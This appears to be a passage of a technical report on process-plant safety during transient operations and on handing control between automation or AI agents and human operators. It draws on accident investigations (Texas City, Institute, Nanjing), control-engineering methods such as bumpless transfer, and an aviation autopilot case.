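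The nuclear crews in Halden's procedure experiment did not face this problem, because the procedure system itself had not failed. Their results support the narrower claim that trained crews can deal with an equipment fault while using a lot of automation. The pooled experiments don't match the situation either, because after a complete breakdown people have to do the task themselves but aren't also receiving plausible advice from the failed machine.

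The closest evidence from professionals is Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, in which wrong advice misled trained pilots. Until someone tests operators in the same way, a plant should assume that experience alone won't protect them from an agent that is wrong without any sign of a fault. The average τ values can't be used to predict how often operators would be misled, because those values don't measure effect size.

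The agent may instead detect that it has reached its limit and signal for help. This case is closer to the 2009 startup trial, in which operators supported the automation when systems failed and experts found no clear loss of performance. That result is mildly encouraging for agents that can detect their own limits, but an agent could miss a gradual change such as dirt building up in a cooling jacket.

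The evidence also doesn't support a general rule that a medium degree of automation is best. Onnasch and colleagues found no such optimum, and the drawbacks tended to grow with each increase in automation. They advised keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever manual takeover is a serious concern. The Idaho results agree with this advice, but no one has yet confirmed it with professional process operators.

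None of the simulator experiments tested the long-term loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. The crews in the startup trial were new to automation that ran a whole plant, so they had learned their skills without it. A few hours in a simulator can show whether a crew stops paying attention or trusts bad advice, but not how well the crew would run the plant by hand after five years of approving an agent's setpoints.

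## Why do accidents cluster around startups, shutdowns and grade changes?

Clarke (2022) writes in *The Hazards of Transient Operations* that, because of better control and shutdown systems, operators may work on a plant for years without going through a transition or an emergency. When a transition comes, out-of-practice operators have to do more of the work, while the plant behaves in ways they are not used to. Far more serious accidents seem to happen during transitions than the time plants spend in them would suggest, although the figures usually quoted are old and hard to interpret.

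### How much more often accidents happen

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency, investigates chemical accidents. Its *Safety Digest* on startups and shutdowns states that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operations. The figure comes from a 1995 guideline by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. That guideline cited a 1992 survey of large property losses by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, so the figure is based on expensive accidents from more than thirty years ago.

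The digest also doesn't specify whether "five times more often" is a rate per hour or a count. If startups took up 2% of a plant's time and had five times the hourly incident rate of normal running, they would account for about 9% of incidents. If there were five startup incidents for every one in normal running, startups would account for 83%. The digest says that most incidents happen during startup, which takes up only a small part of a plant's life. At five times the hourly rate, startups would have to fill more than a sixth of the time to account for most incidents, so a count fits this statement better.

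The digest credits a 2010 study for its other figure, that 50% of refining incidents happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The source is a trade-magazine article by two ExxonMobil engineers, Ostrowski and Keim. Their article, *Tame Your Transient Operations* in Chemical Processing, says that a typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10% of its time in transient operations but has at least half of its process safety incidents then. It cites a 1998 analysis by Duguid for the share of incidents. Duguid analyzed 500 incidents and the share was 53%, according to an industry analyst's blog post, LNS Research's *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents*.

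If a share *s* of incidents happens in a share *t* of the time, the hourly rate during transitions is higher than the rate during the rest of the time by a factor of

*R* = (*s* / *t*) ÷ ((1 − *s*) / (1 − *t*))

With *s* at 0.5 and *t* at 0.1, the factor is 5 ÷ 0.56, or 9. Ostrowski and Keim attribute at least half of the incidents to transitions and put transitions at under a tenth of the time, so 9 is the lowest value consistent with their figures. The factor depends heavily on the share of time spent in transitions. It would be 19 if that share were 5%, and 4 if it were 20%.

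Ostrowski and Keim give the 10% as typical but provide no measurements. Their definition of transient operations is also broad. Besides startups and shutdowns, it includes runaway reactions, responses to critical alarms and even losses of containment. An accident that begins in steady running usually passes through one of these states, so almost any accident could count as transient under this definition. If Duguid sorted the incidents the same way, the 53% partly reflects the definition.

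A valve fitted incorrectly during maintenance is a hazard however long the startup takes, so an hourly rate could also mislead by suggesting that a faster startup is safer. The number of accidents per startup would be more useful to a plant, but none of these works gives it.

Clarke, a risk engineer at the insurer Swiss Re, reports newer figures from a 2016 analysis of large losses in the onshore oil, gas and petrochemical industries. Failures in operations were the main cause of 57% of the losses, and 63% of those happened during transient operations, most often startups, which makes 36% of all the losses. The total share that happened during transitions may be higher, because some losses with other causes, such as worn-out equipment, could also have happened then. Clarke doesn't say how much time the plants spent in transient operations. If it was 10%, the ExxonMobil engineers' figure,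 the formula gives a factor of five, which probably matches the 1992 figure by coincidence.

If accidents were no more likely per hour during transient operations, a 36% share would mean that plants spend more than a third of their time in them, which would be unusual for a plant designed to run continuously. Accidents therefore probably do cluster around transient operations, but nobody can say with confidence whether the hourly risk is four times higher or twenty.

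### What changes when a plant leaves steady running

*Understanding and managing the risk during transient operations* (Vaughen, 2020) reviews more than 50 startup and shutdown incidents. In these incidents, procedures and other administrative controls did not work as planned, and equipment did not perform as expected. Much of that equipment may work well enough in steady running, because engineers set it up for those conditions.

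Take the temperature controller on the polystyrene reactor. Suppose that in steady running the cooling valve is about 60% open, and that opening it by one more percentage point lowers the temperature by half a degree. If each correction has its full effect before the next one, the error left after a correction is

new error = old error × (1 − *K* × *G*)

where *K* is how many points the controller moves the valve for each degree of error, and *G* is how many degrees the temperature changes for each point. With *K* at 1 and *G* at 0.5, each correction halves the error, so a reactor that is 4 degrees too hot is soon 2 degrees too hot, then 1.

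Early in a startup, the reaction gives off little heat and the cooling valve is barely open. Opening the valve from 2% to 3% increases the water flow by about half, while opening it from 60% to 61% increases the flow by less than 2%. Suppose each percentage point now changes the temperature by 2.5 degrees. The same controller, moving the valve one point for each degree of error, turns an error of 4 degrees too hot into 6 degrees too cold, then 9 degrees too hot. Although nothing is broken, the controller makes the swings worse, and an operator who sees this has good reason to switch it to manual.

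Instruments, alarms and interlocks that suit normal operation can cause problems during a startup. A level gauge may cover only the part of a vessel where the level normally is. A low-temperature alarm on a reactor that starts cold is on from the first minute, so it can't warn of a new problem. An interlock that stops the feed when a flow is too low may prevent the plant from starting, so operators bypass it and then have to remember to restore it. Field crews also open and close hand valves whose positions the control system often can't detect, so the control room has to rely on radio reports.

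A plant can also be dangerous after it has shut down. At a First Chemical plant in Mississippi in 2002, staff left about 4,500 litres of mononitrotoluene, a raw material for dyes, in a distillation column they believed they had isolated. Steam leaked through closed valves and heated the chemical. Five weeks after the shutdown, according to the US Chemical Safety Board, the column exploded and injured three workers.

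### Texas City, 2005: a startup

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance. The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) reconstructs what happened from interviews and control-system records.

The tower's level transmitter covered only about 1.5 metres near the bottom. Under the startup procedure, operators were to fill the tower to 50% of that range, then put the level controller in automatic to send liquid to storage. The night crew filled it to 99%, which was common practice. The level had swung widely in earlier startups, and if it fell too far, the furnace that heated the liquid could lose its flow and be damaged. A high-level alarm came on at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on. A second, separate alarm should have sounded, but it failed and nobody noticed.

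The night crew then stopped partway and left a one-line note in the log, although the procedure covered only an uninterrupted startup. When the day crew resumed shortly before 10 a.m., the operator at the control board kept the outlet valve closed because he understood that the heavy product tanks were full. The colleague who had passed on the instruction thought he had said the light product tanks were full. For about three hours, liquid flowed into the tower and almost none flowed out.

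| Time | Level reading, as a share of the transmitter's range | Actual height of the liquid |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 48 m |

The level reading fell as the tower filled. The CSB calculated how the flooded transmitter's reading varied with the density of the liquid. Liquid gets less dense as it warms, which would explain the fall. The operator had seen the level drop during heating in earlier startups, so the false reading looked right to him.

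Comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out would have shown that something was wrong. The instruments showed about 20,000 barrels a day going in and 4,100 coming out. The outflow reading was false, but even with it the tower seemed to be gaining about 660 barrels an hour. The operator's screen showed the liquid leaving the unit but not what was entering it, and the procedure didn't tell him to compare the two.

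At 12:42 p.m., the operator began to open the outlet valve. This was the right remedy, but the hot liquid leaving the tower warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger, and the upper part of the tower heated up quickly. The liquid there expanded and began to boil. By 1:14 p.m. it was spilling over the top, even though more liquid was now leaving the tower than entering it. Relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a vent stack with no flare to burn it off. Liquid shot out of the stack, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. All the dead were contractors who were working in or near trailers beside the unit and weren't needed for the startup.

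BP argued that following the procedures would have prevented the explosion. CSB replied that managers had let the procedures go out of date and had accepted earlier departures from them. CSB had records of 19 startups of the tower over five years, including the one that ended in the explosion. The level went above the transmitter's range in 15 startups, and both the level and the pressure stayed within limits in only one. BP had not investigated any of the 18 earlier startups.

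Few accident reports include such a comparison, because investigators usually look only at the startup that went wrong. This one shows that overfilling the tower was not enough to cause an explosion. This time the outlet was also closed, an alarm had failed and the two shifts had barely communicated. The board operator was responsible for three units, although a staffing assessment had recommended a second person for startups. The crew had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

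### Institute, 2008: a restart with a new control system

On 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two workers. The unit was restarting after a long outage during which Bayer had replaced the vessel and installed a new control system. The account below comes from CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

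The vessel destroyed leftover methomyl, the plant's pesticide ingredient, by heating it in solvent. At about 135 °C, methomyl breaks down soon after it enters, so little accumulates. In a cold vessel it builds up, and if the vessel then warms, a large amount can react at once and release more heat than the cooling can remove. Operators therefore had to add clean solvent, circulate it and heat it before feeding in any waste. Interlocks kept the feed valve closed until these steps were complete.

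This time the operators skipped the solvent and bypassed the temperature interlock. Some of them were used to bypassing it because the heater had trouble reaching the required temperature. They would open the feed about five degrees early and let the heat of the reaction raise the temperature the rest of the way. The programmers of the new control system had also left the circulation interlock bypassed. At about 4 a.m., an operator began feeding waste into a vessel that was nearly empty and still cold, which the temperature interlock would have prevented.

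The waste also contained up to 40% methomyl instead of the usual level of about 22%. A faulty valve and other problems upstream had upset the solvent mixture, so methomyl that should have formed crystals stayed dissolved. When operators opened a centrifuge and found no crystals, they concluded that the unit hadn't made any methomyl yet. Laboratory samples showed that it had, but the staff were busy with other faults and didn't look at the results. The night shift didn't tell the day shift that it had started filling the vessel.

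That evening, the temperature in the vessel rose from just over 60 °C to 141 °C in about four hours. When a high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m., the operator suspected a blocked vent and asked two colleagues to check it. The vent often became blocked in normal running, but the new one hadn't been in use long enough for that. The vessel exploded about eight minutes later, as the two men approached it.

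The new control system made the restart harder. Managers thought the operators needed no formal training for this unit because they had already used the system on a neighbouring one. Some readings appeared in different units of measurement, so the operators attached paper conversion charts to the console, but not all the charts were ready. Several controllers still needed tuning. One operator told CSB that they were "pretty much guessing" when they set the solvent amounts.

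The new software also contained an error. When it switched the vessel from heating to cooling, it closed the valves to both the heater and the cooler, which stopped the circulation. The investigators concluded that this did not cause the explosion. Still, such a fault might never show up in steady running, so engineers have to test the changeover to find it.

It is hard to say how much the new system contributed. Better training might have helped the operators notice the solvent problem sooner, but they were already bypassing the interlock before Bayer replaced the old system.

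### Grade changes

During a grade change, the plant stays hot and full, and most of its instruments stay within their range. The usual loss is off-grade product. If the polystyrene plant makes five tonnes an hour and customers accept no more than 5% of the old plastic, the nine-hour change from 130 °C to 145 °C leaves 45 tonnes to reprocess or sell at a discount. Alhazmi's simulated plant missed its new grade under basic control but never tripped.

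The safety margins still change. With a trip at 160 °C, the reactor runs 30 degrees below the trip at the old temperature but only 15 degrees below it at the new one, where the reaction is also faster. An alarm at 140 °C would sound constantly while the plant made the hotter grade, so the operators might raise it to 152 °C. If nobody lowers it when the plant returns to the first grade, the reactor can be 22 degrees too hot before the alarm sounds.

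The statistics contain little about grade changes. The Chemical Processing article counts only unusual ones as transient operations and gives no separate figure for them. None of the accidents that Clarke and CSB's digest describe happened during a grade change. That doesn't show grade changes are safe, because a batch of spoiled plastic would never appear in a list of major losses.

Two of the accidents suggest how a grade change could become dangerous. At a Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, in 2013, staff were switching from one heat exchanger to its spare while the plant was running. Propane had collected in the spare during 16 months out of use, and closed valves cut the spare off from the relief system. According to Clarke, hot water then entered the exchanger and the propane expanded until the exchanger burst. Two people died. The company had no written procedure for the switch.

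In 2001, a failed startup at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, sent an unusually large amount of partly reacted plastic to a waste tank. The plastic kept decomposing, foamed up and blocked the vent. According to the CSB, three workers died when they tried to open the tank and the pressure blew off its cover. A grade change can also bring idle equipment into use or send a tank material it rarely receives, even if the reactor stays within its limits.

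### Hazard studies of procedures

Engineers usually look for such dangers in advance with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the plant's drawings section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a temperature rose. Clarke criticises many of these studies for concentrating on steady running.

Bayer's 2005 study of the methomyl unit had this weakness. The team assumed that operators followed the procedures and that the interlocks worked in every phase, so it decided that the vessel needed no further protection against a runaway reaction. The team covered 37 sections of the unit in 12 days of about six hours each, or less than two hours per section. CSB notes that most of the operators on the team attended for only a few hours.

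ExxonMobil adapted the method to procedures. The team chooses tasks that could lead to a serious release and goes through the written instructions in order, with operators who know how people really do the job. If a mistake in a step could have serious consequences, the team examines that step using 20 guide words, such as "who", "when" and "how long". At Institute, asking how operators heated the vessel in practice would probably have revealed the bypass.

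The Chemical Processing article reports about 1,200 findings from 27 of these studies, or roughly 44 per study, so there were evidently many gaps to find. But it gives no accident rates from before and after the studies, and its authors worked for the company that was promoting the method internally.

A plant may also need more than one startup procedure. CCPS's *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode* treats a startup after an emergency shutdown separately from one after a planned shutdown. Operators who restart after a trip may find vessels still full of half-reacted material, which instructions for a clean, empty plant wouldn't cover. If an agent carries out some of the steps, the study should also cover what state the plant would be in if the agent stopped between any two of them. At Texas City, the crew stopped the startup halfway, and the procedure did not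 help the next crew.

### Taking over from an agent

No automatic system handed control back to people in either accident. At Texas City, operators filled the tower by hand, although the procedure would have left more of the work to the automatic level controller. At Institute, operators bypassed protection that would have kept the feed valve closed. The accidents therefore show how people can lose track of a plant during a transition, but not whether this happens more easily after an agent has been running it.

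The accidents are also weak evidence for letting an agent run startups. An agent at Texas City would have received the same false level reading. To notice the error, it would have had to compare the flows in and out, and engineers might have left that check out of the agent, as they left it out of the procedure. At Institute, an agent might have read the laboratory results that the staff overlooked, but it would also have been running on a control system that nobody had finished testing.

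Accident reports also leave out the startups that go well. To find out whether taking over from an agent adds risk, researchers would need records of many startups with and without an agent, including uneventful ones. The CSB's record of 19 startups at Texas City is a small example, but none of them involved an agent.

The handovers that did go wrong were between shifts. At Texas City, the day crew didn't know exactly which steps the night crew had completed. At Institute, the day crew didn't know that the vessel was filling. The CSB concluded that the explosion there most likely wouldn't have happened if the shifts had properly informed each other. An operator who takes over from an agent halfway through a startup could lack the same information.

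## What has to pass to the operator when control changes hands?

When an operator takes over from a controller or an agent, the signal to each valve has to continue without a jump, and the operator needs to know what the automation was doing and why. Control engineers have a standard method for preventing a jump in the signal, but it doesn't inform the operator.

### Keeping the valve still

Most regulatory loops use proportional-integral control. On the polystyrene reactor, the controller calculates the opening of the cooling valve as

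*u* = *K* × *e* + *I*

where *u* is the opening in percent, *e* is how many degrees the reactor is above its setpoint, and *K* is how many percentage points the valve opens for each degree. *I*, the integral term, is a running total of past errors. It rises while the reactor is too hot and falls while it is too cold, so it gradually settles at the opening the reactor needs. When the temperature is exactly at the setpoint, *e* is zero and *I* alone determines the opening.

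Suppose an operator has been setting the valve by hand. It is 40% open, and the reactor is at 133 °C instead of 130 °C, so *e* is 3. With *K* at 2, the first part of the formula comes to 6. To keep the valve at 40% when the operator switches back to automatic, the software must set *I* to 34. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. McMillan, in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*, gives the same rule of subtracting the gain times the error from the manual output. He considers it a basic requirement for every loop.

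Without it, *I* may go on adding up errors during manual control, even though the result no longer reaches the valve. If *I* grows by 0.6 points a minute at an error of 3 degrees, it climbs from 34 to 55 in 35 minutes. Switching to automatic then moves the valve straight from 40% to 61%. At half a degree per point, the extra cooling would lower the temperature by about ten degrees if nothing corrected it.

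This build-up is called integrator windup, and it can also happen in automatic mode. On a hot afternoon, the cooling valve may be fully open while the reactor is still too warm. *I* keeps rising although the valve can't open any further. When the reactor cools below its setpoint, *I* has to come back down before the valve starts to close, and by then the reactor may be much too cold. According to *Development of Anti-windup PI Control and Bumpless Control Transfer Methodology*, a study of a feedwater controller, windup can even make a control system unstable.

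The usual remedy during manual control is tracking, in which the software keeps adjusting *I* so that the controller's calculated output equals the operator's valve setting. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a similar adjustment for controllers that have no integral action. Engineers can turn that adjustment off, so an operator can't assume that every loop in the plant will switch smoothly.

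"Bumpless" also has two meanings. An engineer who wrote to McMillan estimated that 99% of the time, people at his company's plants used it to mean that the setpoint also changes to match the current measurement. On the polystyrene reactor, the setpoint would become 133 °C, and the controller would keep the reactor three degrees too hot until somebody changed the setpoint back. In the less common usage, the setpoint stays at 130 °C and the valve opens gradually from 40%. The switch is smooth either way, but an operator who expects one and gets the other may misjudge what the reactor will do next.

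Switching from automatic to manual is simpler. The valve stays at its last position, but the controller stops adjusting it. For example, the controller may have been opening the valve by half a point a minute because the cooling water was getting warmer. Ten minutes after the switch, the valve would be five points less open than the controller would have set it, and the reactor would eventually run about 2.5 degrees too hot. The rise could be larger, because a hotter reaction gives off more heat.

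### What a smooth signal leaves out

An operator who sees a calculated valve opening of 40% can't tell the reasons for it from the number alone. The table lists seven things an operator taking over the polystyrene reactor might need to know.

| Information | Example | What the operator might do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances the controller is compensating for | The cooling water is getting warmer | Leave the valve alone while the reactor heats up |
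| Active constraints | The agent is limiting the feed because the separation equipment is full | Raise the feed and overload the equipment |
| Saturated valves | The cooling valve is fully open | Count on cooling that isn't available |
| Predictions | The temperature will rise for 20 more minutes after the last feed increase | Mistake the rise for a new fault |
| Current procedure step | The startup sequence has heated the vessel but hasn't yet tested the cooling | Skip the test |
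| Bypasses in force | An interlock is off for the startup | Rely on protection that isn't there |
| The agent's plan | The agent cut the feed to prepare for a higher temperature | Restore the feed just before the temperature rises |

The ordinary displays show some of this. An operator can see that a valve is fully open, although it's easy to miss among hundreds of other readings. It's harder to see that the automation is compensating for a problem, such as the dirt in the cooling jacket. Pilots have the same difficulty with autopilots. The predictions and the plan may exist only in the software.

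Model predictive controllers hold a lot of this information. In *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues (2022) list process models, tables of gains, the optimiser's solutions and records of past measurements. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) found that operators' displays for these controllers relied on tables of numbers. Showing everything would not help much either, because an operator taking over mainly needs the few predicted values that show what will go wrong soonest. A controller that forecasts 20 variables over 60 steps has 1,200 predicted values.

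The operator also has to pass information to the automation when returning control to it. The Chemical Engineer's *Switching off* describes an optimiser on an oil refinery's catalytic cracker that operators had switched off and left off for quite a while. An engineer found that nearly all the basic controllers under it were at their constraints, so the optimiser had no freedom to improve anything. According to the article, operators sometimes cause such problems unknowingly through their own changes. A limit that an operator tightens during a fault can stay in place long afterwards, and the optimiser cannot detect that the reason for it has gone.

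### When model predictive control drops out

A model predictive controller may stop because a measurement fails, its computer loses the connection to the plant, or an operator turns it off. The loops below it typically keep working with the last setpoints they received. They switch from what Instrumentation Tools, a technical website, calls a remote setpoint to a local one that the operator can adjust, and no valve needs to move suddenly.

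But the loops no longer work together. On a hot afternoon, the model predictive controller might hold the reactor at 130 °C and keep the cooling valve below 90% open by gradually cutting the feed. If the predictive controller drops out, the feed stays where it is. The temperature controller then opens the cooling valve to compensate for the warmer water, perhaps by one percentage point every four minutes. The temperature stays at 130 °C for 40 minutes, until the valve is fully open and the reactor starts to heat up.

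Companies often use model predictive control to run a plant close to its limits. In *Under the Hood with MPC* (Hebert, 2012), an engineer describes continuously pushing the process against several constraints at once. This increases production but leaves less room for a disturbance when the controller stops.

A controller that drops out during a grade change can leave the plant partway between grades. The controller sends the loops only one planned move at a time, so if it stops when the reactor is at 138 °C on the way from 130 °C to 145 °C, the loops hold 138 °C, perhaps with the feed still reduced for a step the controller never sent. The operator has to decide whether to finish the change, go back to 130 °C or wait, while the reactor makes plastic that fits neither grade.

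The operator also may not notice right away that the controller has stopped. McBul, of the supplier Rockwell Automation, writes that model predictive control runs only every few minutes. Without an alarm, a stopped controller looks the same during those minutes as one that is between calculations.

Restarting the controller needs care too, because its model includes the behaviour of the lower-level control loops. An engineer interviewed in Control Global's *Model Predictive Control* points out that retuning one of those loops can make the model wrong. If a technician retunes the temperature loop while the controller is off, the controller may restart with a model that no longer matches the plant.

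### A wrong measurement during a load change

*Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident in which operators took over too late and then struggled. It happened at an air separation plant that supplies oxygen to a steelworks in Nanjing, China. The plant cools air to between −170 and −190 °C and distils it into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. When the steelworks needs a different amount of oxygen, the plant has to change its load, a transition much like a grade change.

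A model predictive controller normally carried out these changes while an operator supervised. During one change, a key measurement of argon content read about 2.6% below its true value. The controller acted on the false reading and upset the distillation. The operators didn't understand the controller's unusual moves and left it running until the argon content at the top of another column fell below 97% and set off an alarm.

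The operators then switched the controller off, but their manual response was slow and inefficient, according to Yang and colleagues. The argon content fell below 92%, the limit at which production must stop immediately. The accident lasted six hours. The plant had to discharge a large amount of argon, and its oxygen was too impure for the steelworks, which disrupted steel production.

The amount of work the operators took on probably contributed. A 5% load change has to be finished within 20 minutes, and according to plant records, an operator doing it by hand typically makes 80 to 100 adjustments, or four to five a minute. An operator who starts such a change has time to plan the order of the adjustments, but these operators took over partway through, with the process already disturbed. They also had to work out which of the controller's earlier moves to reverse, and a bumpless transfer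 would have left the valves where the controller had wrongly put them.

Yang and colleagues conclude that operators need to know how the controller behaves as well as how to run the plant by hand. They also say the controller should handle wrong measurements better. If it had detected the bad reading, it could have signaled that it needed help before the alarm.

### Planned, requested and forced handovers

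How much the operator can learn beforehand depends on how the handover begins.

| Kind | How it begins | Who is in control until the operator takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | At an agreed time or step | The automation | The operator takes over the cooling valve at 2 p.m. to test it |
| Requested | The agent or the operator asks for it | The automation | The agent reports that the reactor is responding differently from its model |
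| Forced | The automation fails, or the operator has to stop it at once | Only the loops and protective equipment that still work | Model predictive control drops out |

Before a planned handover, the operator can follow the process for a while, as the operators Bainbridge described did before their shifts. If the plant is not in a suitable state at the agreed time, the operator can postpone the handover.

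A requested handover works only if the agent can keep control while the operator gets ready. The engineers have to decide in advance what happens if nobody responds, as they do for an unanswered proposal. If the agent waits five minutes and then switches itself off, the operator gets a forced handover with the process five minutes closer to its limit.

In a forced handover, the operator may have to act before understanding why the automation stopped. The hardest scenario in the simulated formaldehyde plant described by Abbas and colleagues began this way. After a temperature control failed, the volunteers took over the cooling water, but this didn't solve the problem. They had to call a supervisor, who said that a field operator needed to deal with the fault. The operator should therefore be told whether the problem can be fixed from the control room.

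The Nanjing handover was forced in practice, although the operators switched the controller off themselves. They could have done so earlier, but they didn't recognise the need until the alarm sounded.

### Taking over only part of the plant

Operators can take over only some of the controls. They might set the reactor's feed by hand while the temperature loop stays automatic, which leaves them less to do. But the automation and the operator then affect each other's variables.

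*Fixed-point Based Hierarchical MPC Control Design For a Cryogenic Refrigerator* (2017) describes two ways an operator can take over part of the refrigerator's control. The refrigerator has two local controllers, and a coordinator calculates setpoints for both. If an operator takes over one setpoint, the coordinator treats that value as fixed and calculates the best values for the others, and nothing else has to change. If the operator takes over a valve directly, the local controller can no longer use it, and the software has to treat the valve as an outside influence, like a flow from a neighbouring unit. Some handovers of this second kind could threaten stability or require new tuning, according to the paper. It provides a method for checking them, but its simulations don't include such a handover.

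In the study's simulations, the two halves of the refrigerator destabilised each other when each local controller ignored how they interacted. An operator who moves a valve without considering how the controller will respond could cause similar trouble.

Yang and colleagues tried a partial handover on their training simulator. During a load change, a novice took over the valve for the oxygen product while the controller kept the other nine variables. The novice didn't raise the oxygen flow in step with the other flows, and the argon content began to swing. The software had removed the novice's valve from the controller's predictions, so the controller could respond to the novice's moves only after they showed up in the measurements. This was a single run with one beginner, but it shows that giving an operator only one of ten valves doesn't necessarily cut the work to a tenth.

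The operator and the controller can also share a single decision. *Human-in-the-Loop* (2020), a conference abstract, describes a model predictive controller with an adjustable weight for the operator's suggestions. This may be useful for training, but it makes responsibility unclear. If the operator wants the reactor at 128 °C and the controller calculates 132 °C, equal weights might produce 130 °C, which is neither the operator's value nor the controller's. The operator also can't easily learn from the result, because it reflects both inputs.

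A better division may be to let automation do the routine moves and leave the diagnosis to the operator. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* reports a test of this with 11 working operators from a Canadian ethylene plant. On a simulator, a refrigeration compressor tripped, and the operators had to isolate part of the plant and find a valve that appeared closed on their screens but was open. The response took about 120 moves without special automation, but the operators had to make only about eight when a program brought the plant to a safe state.

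The operators reported less workload with the program, and the plant burned off less gas before they found the faulty valve. Smarter alarms, which cut the number of alarms from about 250 to five, also reduced workload but made little difference to the amount of gas burned. This suggests that having fewer moves to make helped the operators find the fault. But they knew beforehand that a valve would fail, and the plant had used a program of this kind for years. An operator who has just taken over from an unfamiliar agent would have neither advantage.

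### How much time the operator has

A pressure that is 200 kPa below its trip and rising by 20 kPa a minute will reach the trip in ten minutes. If the remedy takes three minutes to work, the operator has seven minutes left to start it. An operator who needs two minutes to notice the problem, four to understand it and two to act will take eight, so the plant trips a minute before the remedy would have worked. The general calculation is

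time to spare = (margin ÷ rate of rise) − time the remedy needs − time the operator needs

which here gives 10 − 3 − 8, or −1 minute.

Sounding the alarm 20 kPa earlier would give the operator the missing minute but nothing to spare. Sounding it 100 kPa earlier would leave four minutes to spare, but an alarm set that far from the trip might often go off for harmless disturbances. A summary that helps the operator understand the situation in two minutes instead of four would leave one minute to spare without changing the alarm.

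The calculation also assumes that the pressure rises steadily, but in a runaway reaction it rises faster and faster. If each minute's rise were 10% larger than the last, the pressure would reach the trip in just over seven minutes. The operator would then have about four minutes to respond instead of seven.

Research on automated cars also uses time budgets. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, defines takeover time as the time drivers take to resume control. Takeover times from driving can't be used for a control room, because drivers usually get a request to take over and the car responds almost immediately when they steer. A plant operator may get no request, and may have to wait many minutes after moving a valve to see whether it worked.

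Some figures exist for plant operators, though they measure different things. Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006) reports on 21 professional operators who dealt with simulated upsets at an ethylene site. Those with a display designed to give an overview of the plant took an average of 10.6 minutes to deal with an upset, compared with 18.1 minutes for those with a traditional display. They also dealt successfully with 96% of the upsets, compared with 70%, and noticed 48% before any alarm, compared with 10%.

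Both averages are longer than the ten minutes in the pressure example, but they cover the whole response, including the time the plant took to recover, so they can't be used directly in the calculation. The two groups also came from different units, so the display may not explain the whole difference. The article's author worked for a consultancy and was reporting on a design based on an industry consortium's research.

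Handling a single alarm is much quicker. In Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, professional refinery and pipeline operators took an average of 19 seconds per alarm when 15 arrived every ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds when 30 did. At the higher rate, an alarm arrives every 20 seconds, so about seven of the 30 are still waiting after ten minutes. The operators had no other work during the experiment. In a real upset, the alarm that signals a handover could be in that backlog, and the two minutes allowed for noticing it would be too short.

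Yang and colleagues come closest to timing a takeover from automation. They had two novice operators watch the controller carry out three load changes on the simulator, and programmed it to start making wrong decisions partway through. Neither operator took control until at least 114 seconds after the first wrong decision. Most of this delay probably came from the process, because the effects of a bad move take time to appear. The operator who had trained with the software took over sooner than the one who had trained with the plant's chief operator, but with only one person trained each way, the difference may have had nothing to do with the training. The two novices also had to decide whether to keep trusting the controller, so they were presumably watching for mistakes.

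Researchers have also timed nuclear operators. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) compared their response times to abnormal events on a full-scale simulator with a reliability model's predictions. The predictions depended heavily on how the analyst had classified the operators' behaviour. *ATIM* (2026) measured how long students and experienced operators took to read a procedure and check the matching values on a simulated nuclear control panel, which is only a small part of taking over a plant.

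None of these studies timed experienced process operators from an agent's request for help until they had the plant under control. A plant that plans to use an agent should therefore time its own crews on a simulator, including night-shift crews who don't know a handover is coming. The average response time isn't enough to set the time budget, because about half of the responses could be slower. Unless nearly all responses fit within the available time, the first response has to be automatic.

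## What has aviation learned about pilots taking back control?

Flight recorders log speeds, settings and control positions about once a second, so investigators can time a handover in flight more exactly than anyone has timed one in a control room. The handover went wrong in all three accidents below, each for a different reason.

### China Airlines 006, 1985: an autopilot at its limit

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes what happened almost second by second.

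With that engine dead, the other three pushed the nose to the right, and the aircraft tended to roll the same way. A pilot would correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot couldn't move the rudder, so it held the left wing down by turning the control wheel to the left. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot had to turn the wheel further and further, but its limit was 22.9 degrees.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
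|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

Until 10:14 the aircraft looked almost normal from the captain's seat. The heading had changed by only about 4 degrees, and the wings were nearly level. The turning control wheel was the only sign of how much the autopilot was doing, but pilots don't usually scan the wheel. The captain was watching the falling airspeed, and his hands weren't on the wheel.

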